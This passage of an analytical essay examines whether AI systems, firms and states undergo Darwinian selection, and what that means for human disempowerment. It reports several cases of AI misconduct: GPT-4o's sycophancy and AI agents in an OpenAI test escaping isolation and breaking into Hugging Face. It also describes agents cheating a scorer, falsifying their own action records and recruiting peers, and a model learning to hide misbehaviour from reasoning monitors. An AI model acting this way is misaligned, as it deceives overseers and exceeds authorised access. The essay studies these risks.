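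The second method won slightly more often on average, and the table gives its results. The gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%. The last column is the share of messages that a third model, GPT-4o, flagged as misrepresentation or disinformation:

| Task | Model | Gain | Flagged before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
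| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Both models became less truthful in sales and elections. On social media, Qwen became less truthful, while Llama's posts became more truthful and more popular. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased in both models.

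El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, reflects an increase from less than 2% of Qwen's posts to almost 5%. Some of the other changes are too small to mean much. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, but GPT-4o's count for the original model alone varied between 7 and 11 across checks.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, income and level of education but no biography. The trained models again won more often, and misleading sales pitches and populism again increased, by 18% and 19% on average. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

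Real people also preferred the trained models' writing. In a test of Llama's sales pitches, they chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. That is six points above an even split, almost exactly the gain in the simulation. Most of this gain came from better writing, unless GPT-4o missed a lot of exaggeration. It flagged false claims in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, and even if every one of those pitches had won because of a false claim, they would account for less than half of the gain. If so, a company that looked for the false claims and removed them could keep most of the extra sales.

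The simulation also leaves out what happens after a sale. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Simulated customers never receive the case, so they can't return it, complain or warn others. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented details. Their experiment shows that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but not that a market with refunds, reviews and lawsuits would have the same effect.

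Model providers can also refuse training jobs. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's service rejected the job because it involved elections. They found no comparable restrictions for sales or social media.

In the bidding contest of *Evolving Deception*, agents competed for contracts and improved by rewriting their own instructions. Their deception rate was already above 0.84 before they rewrote anything, so competition can't have created the deception, though it may have strengthened it. This fits Boudry's view that today's deception comes mainly from training. Deceiving more didn't always help. When the researchers explicitly allowed deception, GPT-5 fabricated more but won no more often.

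Market rules can greatly reduce deception. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put simulated online sellers under pressure from higher fees, debt or a price war. When buyers had only the sellers' reputations to go by, deception was about equally common under each kind of pressure. Adding warrants, a form of guarantee, almost eliminated deception under higher fees and debt. Deception was harder to prevent in a price war, where the pressure comes directly from competitors.

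### Passing on strategies for cooperation

Competing agents can also learn to help one another. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports this result for some models, using a donor game with 12 agents. Each agent started with 10 units, and in every round the agents formed pairs of a donor and a recipient. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up, so if a donor gave 5 of its 10 units, the recipient gained 10. The agents then swapped roles and met new partners.

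After 12 rounds, agents have an average of 30,720 units if every donor always gives everything, but still only 10 each if nobody gives anything. However, a donor always has more left if it keeps its units, and it never meets the same partner again, so the recipient can't give anything back. A donor therefore gains from giving only if other agents reward it. So that they can, each donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

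After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each writes its own modified strategy. The new agents therefore inherit strategies, and wealth determines which ones. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times for each of three models.

Cooperation grew in three of the five populations that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those three, first-generation donors gave away between 50% and 54% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. A small difference at the start may have decided the outcome, though five runs are too few to be sure. The GPT-4o populations became slightly poorer in every run, and some Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved for a while and then collapsed.

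Vallinder and Hughes also let donors give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of a recipient's. Claude populations rarely used this punishment and became richer on average, while Gemini populations used it in 14% of encounters and became poorer.

It isn't clear how much of the growth in cooperation was due to selection. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so cooperation might have grown even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Pilgrim and colleagues added random replacement to their own experiment to address this problem.

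The 2024 result is out of date as a comparison of models, and studies of newer models have produced conflicting results. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that a bias towards cooperation survived selection among 12 agents. It contrasts this with a study of hundreds of agents in which newer models made outcomes worse for the group.

In a larger experiment, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 2,000 generations of users who copied the models and attitudes of more successful users, in groups of 4 and 64. When many users each pick the assistant that serves them best, the resulting population of assistants could still serve all of them badly.

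The rules of the game may matter more than the choice of model. In *CoopEval* (2026), agents could use mechanisms such as contracts. Once the population shifted towards the agents that did best under these mechanisms, 90% to 100% of outcomes were cooperative.

Cooperation among agents doesn't necessarily benefit people. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a study in which two selling agents used strategic guidance from a model to coordinate prices, which would have cost customers money in a real market. None of these donor games includes a human whom the agents could help or exploit, so they can't test Hendrycks's prediction that AIs will cooperate with one another and leave people out.

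### When language models are the buyers

El and Zou note that their simulated customers will become more realistic if people let AI agents shop for them. Those agents' preferences would then affect which sellers survive. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested whether language models prefer text written by language models. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. The same models then compared human-written and model-written descriptions in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and chose which item to recommend. Human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing which descriptions the models had written.

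The table shows how often each group chose the item with the model-written description:

| Writer | Item | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

For products, humans clearly preferred the model-written text less strongly than the models did, which suggests that the text wasn't simply better. The gap is smaller for papers and films, and it disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, so the human figures are rough. Laurito and colleagues also can't say what causes the models' preference. The models may favor prose like their own, or they may be biased against signs of a human writer's class or origin.

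Suppose two sellers offer the same product at the same price, but one uses GPT-4 to write the description and the other writes it personally. If 100 shopping agents chose between them at the rate the models did in the experiment, the first seller would make 89 sales and the second 11. The second seller could also pay for a model, an expense that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax" on taking part in the market. In their more speculative scenario, AI-run firms keep the best models to themselves, so people lose sales, have less money to invest and fall further behind. This would threaten people's economic role even if no agent intended to exclude them.

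Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance, although the data can't rule out a preference of up to about four points. This suggests that a seller could satisfy all five models by using any one of the popular ones, so the tax might be low. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest.

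But all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and some later studies that Żatuchin cites found that models favour their own output. In one comparison of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers and nine were biased against them.

Competition might correct the bias against products described by people. The economist Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition, employers who discriminate eventually lose out to those who don't. Similarly, a shopping agent that passes over a better product because a person described it costs its owner money. But if the two products are equally good, the owner loses nothing and has no reason to notice, so human sellers would need a better product to get an equal chance.

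### Copying without evolution

In all of these experiments, the agents depended on researchers to copy them, unlike the AI systems that copied themselves in the experiments Müller and colleagues cite. Hintze found in 2026 that five of nine leading models could write the code for a small model that reproduces, but concluded that training its own offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model.

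Evolution requires variation as well as copying, and the copying errors that supply it might not last. Hintze points out that selection tends to reduce these errors because most are harmful, and that a language model could eliminate its own. A self-copying AI might therefore spread widely without ever adapting.

Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had the variation and selection that exact copying lacks, but they couldn't copy themselves. Researchers could learn more about real markets without giving agents that ability. They could let many lineages of selling agents compete for real customers, who can demand refunds and warn others, and compare them with lineages they replace at random. If the agents still became less truthful over many generations, that would be much better evidence than results from a simulated audience.

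## What is copied and what is dropped among deployed AI systems

Nobody has run that experiment with real customers, but people already copy, alter and abandon AI systems on a large scale. The fullest record comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download and modify. It held 1.86 million models in July 2025 and, according to *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), 2.56 million by February 2026.

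### Family trees on Hugging Face

When people fine-tune a published model and upload the result to Hugging Face, they can tag it with the name of its parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to rebuild the family trees of models on the site. They compared related models by the descriptive text attached to each one, such as its task, licence and languages. They treat this text as the model's DNA, but an uploader can change the licence or forget to list a language without altering the model. The trees also leave out any parent that the uploader didn't name.

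AI models reproduce very unevenly. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants, but only two of the 18 models derived directly from it had descendants of their own. Some other model families run to nearly 40 generations.

Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But siblings were more alike than parent and child, which random copying errors can't explain. Suppose a model has 100 traits and each fine-tune changes ten of them at random. A child then shares 90 traits with its parent and about 81 with a sibling. If everyone makes the same ten changes instead, the child still shares 90 traits with its parent but all 100 with its sibling. Different people therefore seem to alter models in similar ways.

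Child models list fewer languages than their parents, often only English. Their documentation is about half as long, and roughly 30% of them have documentation labelled as automatically generated. Licences differ in 15% of parent–child pairs, and most of these changes are from restrictive commercial terms to more permissive ones.

The licences matter most for control. Google's licence for its Gemma models prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the licence. But when a Gemma derivative has a different licence, that licence most often has no such conditions. People are still breeding these models, but the original developer can't count on later developers to follow its rules.

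### Telling drift from selection

Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drift", meaning that changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. In population genetics, drift means change by chance, and neither sense of the word is the same as selection.

Suppose there are 100 models with restrictive licences and 100 with permissive ones. If each has two children, and 15% of the restrictive models' children switch to a permissive licence, the permissive share rises from 50% to 57.5% in the next generation. This rise involves no selection, because both types have the same number of children. If instead every child keeps its parent's licence, but permissive models have three children each and restrictive ones have two, selection alone raises the permissive share to 60%.

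The family trees show the first kind of change. To detect the second, researchers would have to compare how many descendants otherwise similar models have under different licences. Selection may not explain the shorter documentation either. Laufer and colleagues suspect that common fine-tuning software writes the documentation automatically, so it could get shorter across the whole site even if nobody preferred models with less of it.

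Chance is hard to rule out when most families descend from a few models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same data to trace models that handle images as well as text. Only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-only models gained this ability, while 66% of the fine-tunes of image-and-text models kept it. Donut, a document-reading model, was the parent in 28% of the cases where one image-and-text model was derived from another, and the top three parents accounted for almost half.

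If Donut had some quirk, thousands of users might now be running models with the same quirk, whether or not it helped those models spread. The same quirk becoming common in several unrelated model families would be better evidence of selection.

### How long a leading model lasts

The most capable models are replaced very quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of capability. It counted 17 changes in the top-ranked model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks.

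This would be extremely fast selection if people copied only the leading model. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to assuming this, because it equates a model's fitness with its performance on benchmarks. But the most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a filter that detects explicit images, and the one with the most models derived directly from it was an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. Neither ranks near the top in general ability. A model can also stay in use after losing first place, and when a company's new model overtakes its old one, the lead passes to a successor in the same line.

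The speed does affect what developers can select for. A chatbot's effect on its users' lives may take months to appear, by which time the developer may have replaced it several times. Ratings that users give within seconds arrive soon enough to influence the next version.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI had trouble with such ratings in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company had given too much weight in training to immediate "thumbs up" signals. Three days after the update, OpenAI began to restore an earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

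This supports the worry that pleasing people can produce flattery, but it also shows how much control a developer can have. Unlike a dog breeder, who can't bring back an earlier generation, OpenAI had kept the old weights and could switch all its users back to them within days. By then GPT-4o was more of a series than a single model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that the version in ChatGPT had already had five major updates.

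In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI brought it back. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026.

Users' attachment therefore kept GPT-4o in service for about six months after its maker had meant to drop it. But the company could still withdraw the model because it hadn't published the weights. If it had, admirers could have kept running and fine-tuning GPT-4o for as long as they liked.

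The protest kept GPT-4o available for longer, but it would have a lasting effect on evolution only if OpenAI made later models more like it to avoid another protest. Researchers could test whether the traits that attached users missed became more common in GPT-4o's successors.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could attack computer software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the automated scorer worked,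 so that they could cheat it.

None of this required a history of natural selection. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the main behaviours to training:

| Behaviour | What OpenAI found in earlier training |
|---|---|
| Cheating | It became more common. One agent earned a reward by copying a program that it was supposed to recreate. |
| Breaking into other systems | Attempts became more common in one training run. Some agents earned rewards this way when their own tools could not do the task. |
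| Unauthorised messages | The overall rate stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. |

This kind of training changes a single model and involves no competing lineages. But its results were heritable, because every agent started with the trained weights and any bad habits learned in training.

The task also contributed. The test's 898 problems included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that giving agents the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make them more than a hundred times less likely to break into other systems. Someone who copied only the weights would therefore not necessarily copy the behaviour.

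Some agents also made sacrifices for the others. They ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk, and "recruiters" looked for agents with little working time left and pressed them to volunteer. Hendrycks's argument from kin selection predicts that copies of a model will help one another in this way, but these agents had not undergone such selection. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents. METR likewise found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers".

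The spread of techniques on the message board came closer to evolution. Agents worked out how to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, shared the method and developed better versions. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined used it successfully. Methods varied, agents passed them on, and some spread more than others, so the conditions for selection were at least roughly met. But the spread lasted only a few days, and agents made most of the improvements deliberately.

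One agent refused to join the attack. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, posted on the forum LessWrong, it recognised another agent's activity as malicious. A breeder would want offspring from an animal that behaved this way, but this agent presumably had the same weights as many that joined the attack, so copying its weights would not preserve the refusal. To preserve it, OpenAI would have to train a model on what the agent did.

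Instead, by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove most of the attack, and of the models derived from it. It later paused other training too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, remained in use, and METR's investigators used it to analyse the evidence. Breeders do the same with dangerous animals, but OpenAI acted late, since its staff had linked suspicious activity to the same test on 27 June and decided not to stop it.

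Dropping models that misbehave could also favour models that hide it better. The agents in July often stated their intentions in their written reasoning, which made the investigation much easier. Lo and Zhao cite an earlier experiment in which developers penalised misbehaviour that was visible in a model's reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

The evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, since METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records. Its numbers are therefore estimates, but it had enough direct evidence to establish that the agents cooperated and knew they were exceeding their task.

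### Computer worms

OpenAI could end the episode by turning off the model, but nobody can turn off a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Replying to readers of his essay, Boudry calls worms and viruses a natural experiment. They have spread since the 1980s and can now attack billions of machines, but they have not taken over the internet.

This is good evidence that a program's ability to copy itself doesn't lead to a takeover, but much weaker evidence about programs that adapt. Boudry says that computer worms and viruses constantly mutate, although he and Friederich had argued that most viruses have no source of mutations. Some viruses do rewrite their own code to escape detection, but the new version usually does the same things as the old one. Real improvements have usually come from human programmers.

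A worm also usually depends on a few known weaknesses, which defenders can patch. Suppose each infected machine infects five others on average before somebody cleans it. If the owners of 90% of machines install a patch, that average falls to 0.5 and the worm dies out. An adaptive agent might find a new weakness in half of the patched machines. It could then infect 55% of all machines, and each infection would lead to an average of 2.75 more.

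The July agents showed some of this ability. On 5 and 6 July, after discovering an earlier break-in, OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had begun to exploit a different weakness that nobody had known about. They also found a new way to leave messages for each other.

But unlike worms, which don't depend on any one owner's hardware, the agents depended on OpenAI's. Activity fell sharply once many of their runs had ended, and they left no descendants to continue the attack. An agent built on a published model could avoid this dependence if it found enough hardware to run on without the owners noticing. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses first, as OpenAI now plans to do.

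An escaped agent's behavior would also depend on how people had bred it. One of Boudry's readers points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that humans selected. By the same reasoning, an AI bred to be docile might stay fairly docile after escaping. But agents like those in July would start out with a habit of breaking into other people's computers.

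## Do firms and states evolve towards needing fewer people?

Most AI systems spread because a firm or a government finds a use for them. If competition favours institutions that need fewer people, humans could lose their roles in firms and governments even if no AI system escaped control.

### Selection without intention

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argued that a market selects firms by their profits, whatever their managers intend. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, although none of them knew about the petrol. A firm likewise survives if it makes a profit, whether through skill or luck, and it only has to do better than its actual rivals.

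Alchian gives an example in which wages rise and every employer truthfully says that this hasn't changed the size of their workforce. Firms that already use less labour relative to capital will still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm will come to use less labour. Cheaper AI could have the same effect. Suppose two groups of firms start with equal output, and one needs ten workers per unit of output while the other needs four. If the first group's output shrinks by 3% a year and the second's grows by 5%, the average falls from seven workers per unit to about five in 20 years, although no firm has changed how it works. Total employment still rises by about 15%, because total output grows.

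Alchian compared imitation, innovation and positive profits in the economy to heredity, mutation and natural selection in biology. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued more specifically that firms inherit routines, which are their regular ways of hiring, pricing, producing and looking for improvements. A routine can outlast the employees who follow it, and other firms can copy it.

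Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen argued in *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010) that economies literally meet the conditions for Darwinian evolution, with routines as the replicators and firms as the interactors. Replication requires a copied routine to resemble the original because it got its information from the original. If two firms independently arrive at the same way of handling invoices, this doesn't count as replication.

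According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists credit Alchian's article with reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. Alchian himself claimed less, since the market can choose only among what firms actually try, and the best of these attempts may be poor.

### Where the comparison is weak

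Much of what makes a factory work is knowledge that nobody has written down, so a firm that tries to copy it often ends up with something different. Alchian counted these failed imitations as a source of innovation, but improvements can't accumulate if the copies are too poor. Software reduces this problem because a firm can copy an automated routine exactly.

Managers also change routines on purpose, so design may explain more of the result than selection does. Luck is another rival explanation. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm may have lasted a century by chance too, and we can't tell without knowing how many firms started.

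Selection among firms and states also acts over few generations. According to the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, so war and annexation once removed many states. Conquest has eliminated very few since 1945. Governments now change mostly by copying others or reforming, so natural selection among states is a weak guide to their future.

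Finally, an institution can survive without being efficient. A monopoly has no rivals to lose to, and a government may rescue a failing bank or protect a steelmaker with tariffs. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* separates prices from physical output and finds that demand also affects whether a producer survives, separately from its technical efficiency. A firm that keeps human staff could therefore outlast a more efficient rival if its customers will pay for that staff.

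### Measuring selection among firms

Economists can estimate how much of an industry's improvement comes from selection. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, did this with census data on American factories. Let *s* be a plant's share of its industry, *p* its productivity and *P* the industry's average productivity, all at the start. Δ stands for a change, and a prime marks a value at the end. The change in the average is then the sum of:

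- **Within plants:** *s*Δ*p*, the improvement of plants that stay open, at their original shares.
- **Between plants:** (*p* − *P*)Δ*s*, which is positive when plants that began above average gain share.
- **Cross term:** Δ*p*Δ*s*, which is positive when the plants that improve also gain share.
- **Entry:** *s*′(*p*′ − *P*), for plants that open.
- **Exit:** −*s*(*p* − *P*), for plants that close.

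An invented industry shows how this works:

| Plant | Share of output | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% → 60% | 10 → 11 |
| B | 30% → 20% | 8 → 8 |
| C, which closes | 20% → 0% | 5 |
| D, which opens | 0% → 20% | 9 |

Average productivity rises from 8.4 to 10.0. Plant A's own improvement contributes 0.5, the shift from B to A 0.2, and the cross term 0.1. The new plant adds 0.12, and the closure of the worst plant adds 0.68. Only 0.5 of the 1.6 increase would have happened if no plant had grown, shrunk, opened or closed.

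For plants that stay open, this is nearly the Price equation, with plants as the groups. The between-plant term is selection, and the within-plant and cross terms together are the change inside groups. New plants fit less well, because the Price equation requires identifying their parents. Holm (2014) argues in *The significance of structural transformation in productivity growth* that economists should use Price's equation itself, since the usual method leaves out selection between industries.

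The results for 1977 to 1987 depend partly on what one measures. Multifactor productivity compares output with all inputs, including capital and materials. The second method in the table averages starting and final values, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the data but mixes the cross term into the others:

| Share of productivity growth | Within plants | Between plants | Cross term | Entry and exit |
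|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor, first method | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Output per hour, first method | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |
| Multifactor, second method | 65% | 10% | – | 25% |
| Output per hour, second method | 70% | 0% | – | 30% |

Entry and exit account for between 25% and 30% of the improvement, however one measures them. That exceeds their share of output, since the plants that closed produced 22% of output in 1977 and new plants produced 21% in 1987. The plants that closed had produced roughly 15% less per hour than those that survived, so closures weren't random. Selection among factories therefore contributed to the improvement, but the second method attributes about two thirds of it to changes inside plants that stayed open. Some of those changes may be the result of selection among routines within a plant, which these data don't measure.

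The split varies widely by time and place. In the weak years from 1977 to 1982, the within-plant share under the first method is negative for multifactor productivity and above 100% for output per hour. In *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that new shops displacing less productive ones accounted for virtually all of the productivity growth in American retail in the 1990s. Much of this took place within firms, as chains opened some shops and closed others. A chain that models new shops on its existing ones comes closer to reproducing than most firms do.

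There is no single figure for how strongly markets select among firms. In American manufacturing, entry and exit mattered more in downturns. But when Asturias, Hur and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to Chile and Korea in *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth*, they found that entry and exit mattered more when the economy was growing fast. *Mechanisms of Schumpeterian Competition*, which compares Denmark, Sweden and the United States, finds that selection is strongest in manufacturing.

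### Did factories come to need fewer people?

American manufacturers came to need fewer people per unit of output. Between 1977 and 1987 their output grew by about 15%, while employment fell by about 6%. In steel, where small mills using newer technology competed with old integrated ones, the average worker's plant shrank from 7,000 employees in 1980 to 4,000 in 1985. Most of the growth in steel output per hour happened within surviving plants, many of which cut staff as they improved.

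Steel may not be typical, though. Across all the factories that survived, growth in multifactor productivity had almost no correlation with growth in employment. Some factories that became more efficient cut staff, and others expanded. These figures also don't show who made the decisions. A factory with half its former workforce may still depend completely on the people who remain.

The same method could show how AI spreads. In *Innovation, Productivity Dispersion, and Productivity Growth*, Foster, Grim and colleagues propose that rapid innovation first brings new firms, experiments and wider gaps in productivity, and then successful firms grow while others shrink or close. If AI follows this pattern, heavily automated newcomers should take business from firms that rely on people. If most existing firms adopt AI and survive, the within-firm part should dominate. People might lose work either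 way, but in the second case their own managers would make the decision, and a union or works council could negotiate with those managers.

### How institutions could stop serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens to people whom institutions no longer need. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they benefit from keeping people fed, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

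About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, most people stop earning wages, and firms increasingly produce for whoever still has money, which may mean other automated firms. The change could also speed itself up. Students who expect AI to take over a profession won't train for it, and the resulting shortage gives employers another reason to automate.

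Ideas have likewise depended on people to remember and repeat them. A belief that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic critic's notes, calls this a great point, because competition has so far limited culture to forms that keep people productive and therefore alive. If AI systems create ideas, choose among them and pass them on, harmful ideas could spread without healthy humans.

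Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, where they became training data, and models from other companies can now slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from model to model through the internet. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so we can learn little from it about culture that no longer needs human attention.

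States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers can't mistreat their police and army too badly, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, and used AI for policing and administration, would lose much of its reason to care what citizens want. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain what they mean.

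The authors expect failures in one area to spread to the others, as when the tobacco industry used its profits to influence both governments and public opinion. Fixing a problem in one area can also weaken people's position in another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need again, but they rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

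Their outcomes range from relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little influence, to absolute disempowerment, in which people can't secure basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In the most extreme case, extinction is possible. None of these outcomes requires a conspiracy or AI systems that seek power.

The claim that the loss would be permanent needs more support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. Dependence alone isn't enough, because people routinely delegate decisions and keep the power to take them back. An airline that lets software set its fares can still switch the software off, but it may not be able to set fares by hand anymore, or may be unable to afford to while its rivals still use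 software.

### Criticisms and replies

The most thorough recent criticism of accounts of gradual disempowerment is *Why do we need social singularity?* by the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026). Jedlička objects that they treat technology as the driving force and assume that society gives way. In these accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse and nobody seriously resists. But people react to what they expect. Customers who believe that a bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and citizens who expect AI to make them powerless may strike, riot or elect a government that bans it. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and sudden breaks, some before AI is capable enough to cause the predicted harm.

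Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies will use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that resistance depends on. That is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't show that it will fail, and Jedlička is right that their account includes no opposing force. But mobilisation need not favour human control. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, for example, users protested to get it back.

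Economic critics answer that people could own shares in the automated economy, or that governments could tax it. But many people own no shares, and both remedies rely on courts and governments staying responsive, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

It might also help if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, because everyone could then have an adviser that warned them of lost influence and helped them organise. But Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems isn't sufficient, because an aligned AI will still replace a company's workers if the company wants it to. Good advice also wouldn't make anyone need the people who receive it, so a strike could still fail if the employer could do without the strikers.

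Gradual disempowerment is still a vague concept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even in the narrower case of military AI, researchers need a formal framework that clearly defines it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. These measures would track how much people delegate to AI, but tracking how much influence people keep would also require data on how often they try to overrule an AI system and succeed.

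*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, distinguishes the harm a single conversation can do to a person's beliefs, values or actions from the structural loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A person might get excellent advice in every conversation and still lose all say over the government. The study also predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against autonomous agents. In that case, some people would keep their influence longer than others, and the first to lose it would be competing against other people with better tools.

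### War, armies and the vote

In a later post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit reduces the argument to the claim that institutions treat people well mostly because people are useful to them. Historical cases can test this claim. Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), in which rulers who needed money and soldiers for war had to bargain with the people who could supply them. In return, subjects gained courts, assemblies and eventually rights.

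But being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to cooperate. Tilly also described states such as Russia, where rulers took much of what they needed by force and bound peasants to the land. Slaveholders in the American South depended on the labour of people to whom they gave no rights.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan's work on education to support the idea that states invest in people they depend on. Paglayan (2022) argued that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts to teach obedience. This fits the claim that states need compliant citizens, but it is weak evidence that this need makes states serve their citizens' interests.

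Mass armies seem to fit the argument better. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. Other cases fit it less well. Women in New Zealand could vote from 1893 without serving in any army, and Swiss women couldn't vote in national elections until 1971, although they worked and paid taxes.

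Statistical studies mostly suggest that governments extended the vote because they feared revolt. Adam Przeworski (2009) examined extensions of the vote around the world and concluded that poorer men had generally won it by fighting for it, whereas parties later gave women the vote to gain an electoral advantage. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries. War may have contributed, since men with military training are dangerous to ignore, but these results suggest that people's usefulness was only part of the reason they gained the vote.

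This barely improves the outlook for an automated state, because automated surveillance and policing could also weaken the threat of revolt, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. If fear of revolt mattered more than the need for labour, control over police and soldiers would deserve more attention than the number of jobs.

A right, once won, can also outlast one of the needs that helped to produce it. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. But both governments still needed workers and taxpayers, so these cases show only what happens when a state stops depending on its people in one way.

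### States that live on oil

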